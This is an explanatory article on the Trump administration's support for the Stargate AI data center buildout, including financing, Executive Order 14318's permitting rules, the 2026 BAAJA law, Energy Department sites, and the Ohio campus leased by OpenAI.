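# The Trump administration's stance on Stargate and on government backing for private AI data centers

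## The Stargate launch and what Trump promised

Stargate is a private plan to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States at a cost of up to $500 billion. The main partners are OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; SoftBank, a Japanese investment group; and Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company. President Donald Trump hosted their announcement of the plan at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Private investors and lenders were to pay for it, while Trump mainly offered easier access to electricity and faster permits. His administration has since gone further in supporting industries that supply such projects, lending to power companies and taking an ownership stake in a chipmaker, and people now disagree about how far the government backs the buildout.

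An AI data center is a group of large buildings full of specialized chips that a company uses to train its AI models and run them for customers. Developers describe its size by the electricity it needs. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough for nearly a million American homes, and several Stargate campuses are expected to need more.

### The partners and their money

OpenAI's launch statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), listed four investors that were to provide the first funding in return for part ownership: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took financial responsibility for the venture, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. OpenAI took operational responsibility. Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia were to build and run the computing system with OpenAI, while Microsoft and the chip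 designer Arm joined as technology partners. The US government was not listed, so Abu Dhabi's was the only government with a stake in Stargate at its launch.

The partners planned to start with $100 billion and add $400 billion over four years. They did not have all of this money and had not claimed to. The Information, a technology news site, reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had each committed $19 billion for a 40 percent stake in the venture. SoftBank was to raise part of the first $100 billion as debt from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). Such an arrangement depends on lenders believing that OpenAI will earn enough to pay for the computing, and OpenAI was then a young company with large losses.

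### What Trump offered on January 21

Trump introduced Stargate as a new American company that "will invest $500 billion at least" and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately," according to the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). The partners were more careful about the money. Son spoke of putting $100 billion to work at once, "with a goal of" reaching $500 billion within Trump's term, and OpenAI's statement used the word "intends." OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a higher jobs figure than Trump, hundreds of thousands, but no date. Nobody distinguished temporary construction jobs from permanent ones.

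Trump, who had declared a national energy emergency the day before, said he would "help a lot through emergency declarations." He said the partners would need a great deal of electricity and that his administration would make it easy for them to generate it at their own sites. Connecting a large new customer to the public grid can take years, so a developer that can build a gas plant next to its data center may open much sooner. When a reporter asked whether he would cancel former President Joe Biden's order opening federal land to data centers, Trump said he would not and that he would like to see such land opened.

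Trump gave the partners his public endorsement and promised help with power, permits and perhaps land. He did not offer them a grant, a loan or a federal contract. His promises were general, and the one about permits became detailed instructions to federal agencies only in July 2025, with Executive Order 14318.

The executives gave Trump a good deal of credit in return. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the project would be impossible without him, and Son said the partners would not have decided on it had Trump lost the election. Those claims are hard to reconcile with Ellison's statement at the same event that ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company filings, dates the first land clearing there to May 2024 in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Trump's victory may well have affected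 the size of the sum the partners were willing to announce, but work on the first campus had begun before the election.

### Musk's charge and Trump's answer

Elon Musk made the first public attack on Stargate within hours. He had spent $270 million on the 2024 election campaign and had a prominent role in the new administration, as Fortune (2025) noted. He also owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and was suing Altman's company. "They don't actually have the money," Musk wrote on X, adding that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured," as quoted in CTV News' *Elon Musk bashes the US$500 billion AI project Trump announced*. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the site in Texas. The White House also defended the announcement.

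Musk offered no evidence for his figure beyond saying that he had it "on good authority." He and Altman were also partly talking about different things. Musk was counting money already secured, whereas the partners had announced a four-year investment that they would finance partly by borrowing. Developers rarely have the full price of a building in hand when work begins. Musk's complaint still had some merit, because "will invest $500 billion" was a loose description of a plan whose later stages had no publicly disclosed funding commitments.

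On January 23, reporters asked Trump whether it was true that the partners lacked the money. He said he did not know, but that they were the ones paying: "The government's not putting up anything." The wording is the same in Mediaite's *'Does It Bother You?'* and in the report that ThePrint carried. Trump added that the partners were very rich people, "so I hope they do."

Two days after calling Stargate the largest AI infrastructure project in history, the president would not vouch for its financing, which he treated as the investors' problem. His answer described the deal as it stood in January 2025 and did not rule out federal money later. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further that November, when he said there would be "no federal bailout for AI."

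### What the partners had built by late 2026

Stargate's planned capacity grew quickly. In September 2025 the partners added five sites, which brought their plans to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion in investment over three years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). In April 2026 OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029.

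OpenAI dated the 10 GW goal to the launch, but its launch statement gave a target only in dollars. Securing capacity also means having agreements for it, which is far from having chips running. In the month of that milestone, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites with over 9 GW planned between them. Epoch AI estimated, in a correction a week after publication, that about 0.3 GW was operating, all of it in Abilene.

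Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November, which would bring the campus to 824 MW, at a capital cost of about $31 billion. These figures cover the computing equipment alone. With cooling and other needs, the campus draws about 1.2 GW. Oracle's summary *From the Q4 Earnings Call* and Epoch AI's page *OpenAI Stargate Milam* show that the other sites are well behind. The planned sizes below are Epoch AI's from April 2026.

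| Site | Planned size | Owner of the chips | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Oracle | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Oracle | First delivery due in the first half of 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Oracle | First delivery due in the first half of 2027 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SoftBank | No computing online in July 2026 |
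| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Oracle | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Oracle | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

Abilene's $31 billion is about 6 percent of $500 billion. The partners have spent more than Abilene's $31 billion in total, since construction costs money before a site opens, but the total isn't public. Work continues, and on November 19, 2026, Texas permitted a gas plant of about 2.6 GW for the Shackelford County campus, as Michael Thomas (2026) reported in the *Cleanview Newsletter*. Trump had talked about this on-site generation at the launch, though the state issued the permit.

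OpenAI also dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took up the neighboring 900 MW project instead. The venture itself changed more. The partners argued for months about who would control the sites, then compromised on Milam County. According to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, SoftBank's energy subsidiary, SB Energy, develops and owns the campus, while OpenAI controls the design and signs a long lease.

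Leasing then became the general rule. OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favor of separate deals with Oracle and others, according to *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, Tom's Hardware's summary of a Financial Times report. OpenAI now calls Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy." Its biggest Stargate deal is to lease a 10 GW campus in Ohio from SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

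OpenAI has a very large campus in operation and others on the way, and it trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, so it would be wrong to call Stargate a failure. But Trump presented Stargate as a single company with $500 billion to invest, and it has become a collection of contracts in which other firms own the buildings and chips and OpenAI promises to pay rent. What the government is backing therefore depends on which of those firms it helps.

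### Is it a Manhattan Project?

Almost as soon as Trump announced Stargate, commentators compared it to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The administration likes the comparison too, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called AI data centers on federal land "the next Manhattan Project." Even before the announcement, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

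The comparison to the Manhattan Project, if anything, understates Stargate's size. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money, and Abilene alone has cost about as much. But the comparison is misleading about who pays. Congress financed the bomb from the wartime budget, and most of its members did not know what they were paying for. Stargate's money comes from shareholders and lenders, who will lose it if demand for AI disappoints. Federal loans or guarantees could move some of that risk to taxpayers, but Trump offered neither at the launch.

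Ownership also differs. The government owned the uranium and plutonium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, though private contractors such as DuPont ran them. Oracle and SoftBank own the chips at Stargate's sites. If a company builds on federal land, as Wright has in mind, the government owns the land and can set terms in the lease, which gives it influence but not ownership of the machines.

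General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the Manhattan Project and decided what its contractors built and where. Stargate has no equivalent official. When OpenAI gave up the larger Abilene expansion, it made a business decision about its own computing needs, and there was no national plan that a federal official had to approve changing.

The two projects also differ in who receives the product. The Army received the bombs, while OpenAI gets Stargate's computing power and sells the resulting models to consumers and businesses around the world. The US government is one possible customer among many.

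Defenders of the Manhattan Project comparison could reply that they mean the urgency and the fear that a rival power will succeed first. Trump spoke about China in this way at the launch, and OpenAI's statement promised "a strategic capability" for national security. The comparison is fair in that sense, but it is misleading when it suggests public control. The government so far cannot decide what Stargate is for, though a listener who hears "Manhattan Project" may assume that it can.

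The Genesis Mission, which Trump established by executive order in November 2025, is closer to the Manhattan Project than Stargate is. The Energy Department directs it and uses its own national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data to build AI for research. Companies take part as partners, but the program's purpose is public science. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

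The government and the Stargate partners also describe their aims differently. In its launch statement, OpenAI said the partners looked forward to building AGI. Altman told Trump that the project would allow "for AGI to get built here," and Son predicted that AGI would come "very, very soon," followed by artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Trump used neither term that day. He asked Altman about curing diseases and otherwise talked about jobs, investment and China.

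The administration's main AI documents of 2025 have the same emphasis. The executive order that Trump signed two days after the launch made "global AI dominance" the policy of the United States, to promote prosperity and national security. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is also about winning a race against other countries. Neither document names AGI or superintelligence as a goal. The administration can therefore count a new data center as a success once it is running in the United States, even if it never produces the technology that OpenAI wants it for.

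## Faster permits: the AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14318

At the Stargate launch, Trump promised help with permits but did not specify which ones. The White House gave details on July 23, 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan and Trump signed Executive Order 14318. Both deal with federal permits. A data center on private land may need very few of these, but the companies that supply its electricity often need more.

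### Which permits a data center needs

Because a data center sits on a single site, a city, county or state usually decides whether a company may build it. States also approve most power plants and transmission lines. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

| Part of the project | Who usually decides | Federal role |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on private land | City, county or state | Army Corps of Engineers permit if builders fill wetlands or streams |
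| On-site gas plant | State | Federal law requires air permits, which state or local agencies usually issue |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Always needs FERC approval |
| New nuclear plant | State and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Always needs a federal license |
| Transmission line | State | Corps permit at some water crossings |
| Anything on federal land | The agency that manages the land | Always needs that agency's approval |

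Even the air permits have been a light burden so far. In November 2025, Virginia had over 660 data centers, more than any other state, and its environmental agency listed 184 preconstruction air permits for them. Most were for diesel backup generators. A campus that runs on its own gas plant usually faces a stricter review, but the state tends to decide those permits too, as Texas did for Stargate's Shackelford County site.

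Developers complain about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) more than any other federal law. It requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they take a major action. An agency may have to write a long environmental impact statement or a shorter assessment. It can skip both if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has found normally harmless. NEPA binds only federal agencies, so a state permit does not normally trigger a review. A company that buys private land, connects to the local grid and stays out of wetlands may never need a NEPA review, but one that wants a federal site probably will.

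### What the Action Plan recommended

FedScoop, a news site about government technology, counted seven energy recommendations in the Action Plan. The White House wanted new categorical exclusions for data center work that normally has no significant environmental effect. It also wanted to extend FAST-41, a program that gives large projects a coordinated and published permit schedule, to all eligible data centers and their energy projects, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). Agencies with a lot of federal land were to look for sites for large data centers and the power plants to run them.

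The AI Action Plan also recommended considering a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers. The Army Corps of Engineers uses such permits to approve a category of work in advance, so each developer doesn't have to apply separately. Inside Climate News reported in *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules* that environmentalists objected because companies could then build without first telling the public about the effects on local water. The headline overstated the plan, which made recommendations but did not itself waive any rules. The law firm Sidley noted in *White House AI Action Plan Signals Environmental Regulation Reform for Data Centers* (2025) that the White House had not specified what further legal authority it would need.

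### Who qualifies under the order

Trump's order turned most of the recommendations into instructions. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a Data Center Project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new electric load for AI, which includes training and running models, simulation and generating synthetic data. It also covers projects that supply data centers, such as power lines, gas pipelines and factories for chips or turbines.

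Either kind of project becomes a "Qualifying Project" if it meets any one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as the Commerce Secretary determines.
- It adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

A Data Center Project by definition adds more than 100 MW of new load, so it always passes the second test. The other tests therefore matter mainly for suppliers. A transformer factory that uses little power could still qualify because it costs $500 million or because a cabinet secretary chooses to include it. The order sets no standard for deciding what "protects national security." Its list of supplier equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power but does not mention wind or solar.

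### What agencies must do for these projects

Agencies had ten days to list any existing categorical exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects, so that other agencies could adopt them. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality was to work with agencies on new ones. An agency may rely on "any sufficient basis" it chooses to establish a new exclusion, but exclusions are still only for actions that normally have no significant environmental effect.

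The federal permitting council may put a Qualifying Project on its public dashboard within 30 days after an agency reports it. The council must then quickly move eligible projects into full FAST-41 coverage, under which agencies follow a joint timetable. The timetable makes delays easy to see, but an agency can still refuse the permit.

Trump also instructed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change its air, water, toxic-substance and cleanup rules where they slow these projects. The EPA had to identify polluted sites that developers could reuse and write guidance on reusing them within 180 days. Reusing old industrial sites is one of the less contentious parts of the order because they may already have roads and a grid connection. The Army also had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide water permit.

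Once the government has identified federal sites, agencies are to hold one broad consultation on how the next ten years of common construction work could affect endangered species. Otherwise, they might have to repeat much of the same analysis at each site.

After consulting industry, the Interior and Energy departments must offer companies authorizations to use the sites that the departments identify. The Defense Department has more discretion, because it has to look for sites on military bases only when its secretary thinks this necessary or desirable. It must lease those sites competitively. Section 3 of the order covers loans and other financial support, and Trump also changed how such support affects environmental review.

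### The 50 percent rule

In 2023, Congress decided that a federal loan or guarantee is not a "major federal action" under NEPA if the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses the money. Under Trump's Executive Order 14318, agencies must presume that they lack substantial control when federal assistance covers less than 50 percent of a project's total cost.

Suppose a company plans a 1 GW data center for $30 billion. If the government lends it $10 billion, the loan covers 33 percent of the cost. The order presumes no substantial federal control, so the loan alone triggers no NEPA review. A $16 billion loan would cover 53 percent, and the presumption would not apply. The agency would then have to assess how much control it had, and might still find too little to require a review.

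The order does not define "total project costs," and at Stargate's sites one company often owns the building while another owns the chips. The share of costs a federal loan covers therefore depends on whether the agency counts the chips. If $18 billion of the hypothetical project's cost were chips owned by a tenant, and the agency left them out, the same $10 billion loan would cover 83 percent of the remaining $12 billion.

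The presumption is also easier to defend for some loans than for others. A lender that provides a third of the money can have a lot of control if the contract lets it approve the design or choose the power source. A judge would start from the statute, which sets no percentage.

A lease of federal land is considered separately from a loan because the agency is deciding what a company may do on public property. If the hypothetical data center moved to Energy Department land, the $10 billion loan would still be presumed exempt from NEPA review, but the lease could require one unless a categorical exclusion covered it. The same is true of an Army Corps of Engineers permit to fill wetlands.

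### The break with Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He instructed the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites and lease them competitively to AI companies. The companies were to pay for construction, meet labor standards, and bring enough new clean power online to match what their data centers would use.

Trump said at the Stargate launch that he would keep Biden's Executive Order 14141, but he revoked it six months later in section 4 of Executive Order 14318. The new order kept the use of federal land, dropped the clean power and labor conditions, and extended federal help to large projects on private land. It also did not require developers to pay for the grid upgrades they need, an issue Congress returned to in 2026.

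### What agencies and courts have done

The Energy Department acted fastest, choosing four of its sites for data centers by July 24, 2025. That September, the EPA said companies could start building the parts of a plant that emit no pollution before getting an air permit, and it promised a rule to that effect. This helps data center developers because they can build the server halls while the state is still reviewing the air permit for the generators.

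The Corps reissued its nationwide permits in January 2026 and named data centers among the developments its existing commercial permit covers. However, that permit applies only if a project destroys no more than half an acre of wetlands or other nontidal waters. A campus of several hundred acres can easily exceed that limit, so the change is much smaller than environmentalists had feared.

No court appears to have ruled on the order or its 50 percent presumption by early December 2026. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and opponents generally have to wait until an agency applies it to a particular project before they can sue. Such suits had already become harder to win in May 2025, when the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews.

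Some Republicans wanted more protection from lawsuits. The Protect American AI Act would have shielded data center permits from challenges over their environmental reviews, but the House Judiciary Committee put off its vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026). In *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, the environmental law group Earthjustice took credit for stopping the bill.

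### The 2026 permitting law

Congress then passed a much broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate approved it 62–33 on November 19, 2026, and the House approved it 249–176 on December 1. Trump signed it two days later, ending a fight that had deeply divided Democrats (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*).

Opponents of a project now have 150 days instead of six years to challenge its environmental review, and only those who commented during the public comment period can sue. A judge who finds the review inadequate can send it back to the agency for correction but cannot cancel the project's approval, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures. As they do so, they will need to check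 Trump's 50 percent presumption, because it rests on the definition of "major federal action," which the bill also changed, according to CRS's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

BAAJA also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades needed to serve them. States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates, and utilities must report their sales to data centers separately. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, is one of the bill's four sponsors. His office said data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy, as Edwards (2026) reported in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. The figure comes from a consultancy's report that a sponsor chose to cite, so it is best read as the supporters'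 estimate. A smaller program offers technical advice to local governments dealing with proposed data centers.

The sponsors made their case in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). Heinrich said the bill would stop data centers from leaving the cost of grid upgrades to American families. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, complained that the country once built projects like the Hoover Dam "in years, not decades." Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, expected the bill to "flood the grid with clean, affordable energy." Wind and solar farms depend heavily on new long-distance power lines, which explains why the renewable energy industry and many environmental groups took opposite sides.

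In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (2026), published in *The Nation*, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis and Matthew Scherer attacked the bill as a set of giveaways to the AI sector and part of a White House plan to shield AI from economic reality. Two academics, Cha and Kircher (2026), argued in a memo to congressional staff, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, that the bill would speed up data centers against voters' wishes and do little or nothing to lower electricity bills.

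BAAJA offers AI companies faster approvals and assigns them a larger share of grid costs. It isn't a bailout, because it doesn't give public money to a company that would otherwise fail. It still benefits AI companies, since power is the main obstacle to new data centers and the law speeds up pipelines, transmission lines, and wind and solar farms. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejected both the claim that the bill does nothing for the industry and the claim that it benefits the industry without any drawbacks.

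The critics have a stronger argument about the courts. David Bookbinder, an opponent of the bill, conceded in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that 150 days is enough time for people who have followed a review to decide whether to sue. He was more worried that winning would achieve so little. In a second memo, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), he argued that agencies will put minimal effort into reviews if a bad one has no consequences for the project. A review that an agency corrects after the building is finished does not help the neighbors much, though developers can answer that the old system let a paperwork error stop construction for years.

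BAAJA also makes it harder for a future administration to withdraw permits a project already has. The sponsors wanted this partly to protect wind and solar farms from hostile presidents, but it also protects a data center's gas pipeline. A later president could revoke Trump's data center order with one sentence, as Trump did with Biden's, but undoing BAAJA would take another act of Congress.

### What faster permits cannot fix

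A developer with every permit may still wait years for a large gas turbine because manufacturers have more orders than they can fill. Trump's order could help a little, since a turbine factory can be a Qualifying Project, but a new factory takes time to build and staff.

Grid connections are slow for similar reasons. Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator has to study whether it would endanger reliability and what upgrades it would require. Large data centers often go through a comparable study, but there is no standard federal process for it. In the part of Pennsylvania that the utility PPL serves, data centers in advanced planning would need over 13 GW. According to CRS, PPL estimates that the area will be 6 GW short of generation within five or six years if all of them open. BAAJA contains reforms to transmission planning and connection queues, but FERC has to carry them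 out and must now decide which parts of a large new workload to do first (McCarthy 2026, *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*).

States and local governments also keep most of their authority over data centers. Texas, which has welcomed Stargate, passed a law in 2025 requiring large data centers to reduce their demand or accept disconnection when electricity runs short. Elsewhere the obstacle is getting permission to build. In Heatmap News' polling, 71 percent of Americans said in 2026 that they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. A county board that agrees with them can refuse to rezone the land.

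## Federal sites and the power to run them

Unlike a county board, the Energy Department can offer developers thousands of acres that it already owns, often beside transmission lines that once served Cold War nuclear plants. It began looking for private data center tenants in April 2025 and had named developers at three sites by late 2026. The largest project is a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant. Each project also includes new power plants.

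### Sixteen candidate sites

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites from a list of 16 to open first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. At each site it was to request proposals, pick a developer and negotiate a lease. It requested proposals for all but Paducah that September, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

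| Site | Land | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | 3,103 acres in ten tracts | Amentum picked in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Paducah | Former plant site of about 3,550 acres | Brookfield and NextEra picked in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | Two locations | Department not accepting proposals as of August 2026 |
| Idaho | About 44,000 acres | Initial proposals due in November 2025 |

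At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum. The plan is for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site generation, from natural gas at first and nuclear reactors later. Amentum can now negotiate a lease, but any agreement will still need permits and safety reviews (NNSA, 2026).

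The Paducah plan is larger. Brookfield, an investment firm, would develop and run a 1.8 GW data center as part of a $100 billion complex. NextEra Energy would build and own 2 GW of gas generation and 2.6 GW of battery storage. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, but Kentucky's utility regulators must first approve the power agreement, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). That story also covered the Ohio and South Carolina projects and named no developer for Idaho.

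An invitation to bid does not guarantee a project, as Oak Ridge shows. The Department of Energy promoted two locations there in October 2025 but later shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky and declined the proposals it had requested, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The department now promotes Oak Ridge as an "American Energy Hub," its name for former weapons sites it wants to reuse for energy and manufacturing, according to its *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State Launches Nation’s Next American Energy Hub* (2026).

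### What the government gives and what developers pay

Under the 2025 requests for proposals, the government supplies the land. The developer pays to build, run and eventually dismantle the project, and must arrange its own grid connection.

Land is a small part of the cost of a data center, so a site's existing infrastructure may be worth more to a developer than the land itself. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary developing the Ohio campus, has told investors that nearby transmission lines have spare capacity partly because the old uranium plant closed. The project may also use the department's water system.

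In return, the Department of Energy gets help with an expensive cleanup. It expects the work at Paducah to cost about $17 billion and last until 2065. In Ohio, SB Energy has agreed to help pay for the cleanup, according to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). The department did not state the rent in its Ohio or Savannah River announcements, so it is hard to judge whether developers are getting a bargain.

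### The Portsmouth project

The Portsmouth Site in Pike County, Ohio, was on the list of 16 sites but not among the four the department chose to open first. It stopped enriching uranium in 2001. On March 20, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick broke ground there for a 10 GW data center campus. The plan included 10 GW of new generation, 9.2 GW of it from gas.

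Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants, part of the $550 billion it promised to invest in the United States under a trade deal that also lowered American tariffs on Japanese goods. SB Energy is to spend another $4.2 billion on transmission lines with the local utility, AEP Ohio, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

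OpenAI became the tenant on August 17, 2026, when it agreed to lease about 8 GW of computing capacity for 20 years. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gave the term as ten years, but OpenAI (2026) gave it as 20. The whole campus would draw about 10 GW. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028, powered largely by the existing grid, and the rest by 2032. OpenAI will start paying only as SB Energy completes capacity, so SB Energy has to finance construction before it collects rent.

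OpenAI's announcement of the Ohio campus did not use the name Stargate. The law firm Morrison Foerster, which advised SoftBank on SB Energy's smaller campus in Milam County, Texas, called that campus a Stargate site in *MoFo Advises on SB Energy Investment* (2026). The Ohio campus still fits OpenAI's description of Stargate as the umbrella for its computing strategy, and it has the same tenant and SoftBank developer as the Milam County campus, so the missing name makes little practical difference.

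### Who would own the land and the power plants

The campus is less of a federal site than the groundbreaking suggested. The Energy Department said in March that SB Energy was leasing federal land and would begin on 189 acres of it. But SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, filed to seek coordinated federal permitting, describes a complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. In August, it was still unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would stand on federal land, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026).

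SB Energy's complex would be on private land but still needs a federal review. It would take up nearly 14 acres of wetlands, according to *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) from Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental group's news service. The Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permit has a half-acre limit, so SB Energy has applied for an individual permit, which requires a NEPA review.

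| Part of the project | Planned owner | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Energy Department | SB Energy, as leaseholder |
| Private land | SB Energy | SB Energy |
| Data centers | SB Energy | Investors and lenders, then OpenAI through rent |
| Gas plants | Commerce Department and a Japanese state-bank entity | Japan, under the trade deal |
| Transmission lines | AEP | SB Energy |

The ownership of the gas plants is the most unusual part of the deal. In March the Energy Department said SB Energy would build them. SB Energy has since told investors it does not expect to own or operate them, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* (2026). A SoftBank affiliate would run the plants for a company jointly owned by the US Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC). The federal government would be part owner of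 power plants that mainly serve one private campus.

In its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), SB Energy disclosed that it had no agreement, "binding or non-binding," with any government body about funding, building, owning or running the plants (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Route 23, Ohio*). Part ownership would presumably give Lutnick's department a say in who gets the power and at what price, but SB Energy has no contract that sets either.

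JBIC decided to fund the project before the documents for an environmental review existed. The developers had not yet settled exactly where the turbines would go, according to JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026).

SB Energy wrote in its permitting notice that it expected no federal financing for the data center. That is accurate but incomplete, because the campus cannot reach its full size without the gas plants, and the Commerce Department awarded their funding, according to the same notice. Although the money is Japanese, the United States gave tariff relief to get it and could have directed it elsewhere. It is reasonable to count the $33.3 billion as government support, though it exposes American taxpayers to less risk than a federal loan would.

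### Nvidia's guarantee

Lenders to SB Energy have to consider whether OpenAI can keep paying rent for 20 years. The administration ruled out a federal backstop for AI companies in November 2025. In Ohio, Nvidia took on part of that risk instead by agreeing to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments.

Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI became insolvent or missed payments and did not make them up. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI said that Nvidia's credit support applies to the first 4.25 GW of computing capacity, a little over half of what OpenAI is leasing. Nvidia also prepaid $1.5 billion for shares in SB Energy and agreed to buy another $1.5 billion when the company goes public. Nvidia will be the campus's only supplier of AI chips.

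Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia is helping to finance the buildings that will house its own products. Axios quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejecting the charge: "Is this circular financing? No. OpenAI will pay the lease." His answer holds only if OpenAI can pay, and Nvidia's guarantee exists in case it can't. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling too. Lenders are still better off with the guarantee, and Nvidia's shareholders bear the risk rather than the public.

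### Progress in Ohio since August

SB Energy filed for its IPO about two weeks after the OpenAI deal. It had never operated a data center, and it had lost $3.2 billion on $139 million of sales in the first half of 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported. By October it was considering delaying the offering until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. The Energy Department continued to support the project, and Assistant Secretary Tim Walsh promoted it in Cincinnati that month (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

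Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the sites of the first two buildings but no foundations. The gas plants are further behind. Ohio's power siting board scheduled hearings on a 1.77 GW plant for December 10 and January 6. By mid-November, nobody had filed a full application for a 5 GW plant or applied to build the gas pipeline. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November to step back from reservations for power equipment, though SB Energy says it can get turbines on time.

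Pike County published proposed terms for the campus on November 18. SB Energy would pay no property tax on its buildings for 15 years and would instead make payments worth $1.5 billion. It would owe $120 million of that whether or not any building operates, but the county would receive the full amount only if SB Energy completes all 17 planned buildings. Pike County (2026) was still seeking public comments and had not signed an agreement.

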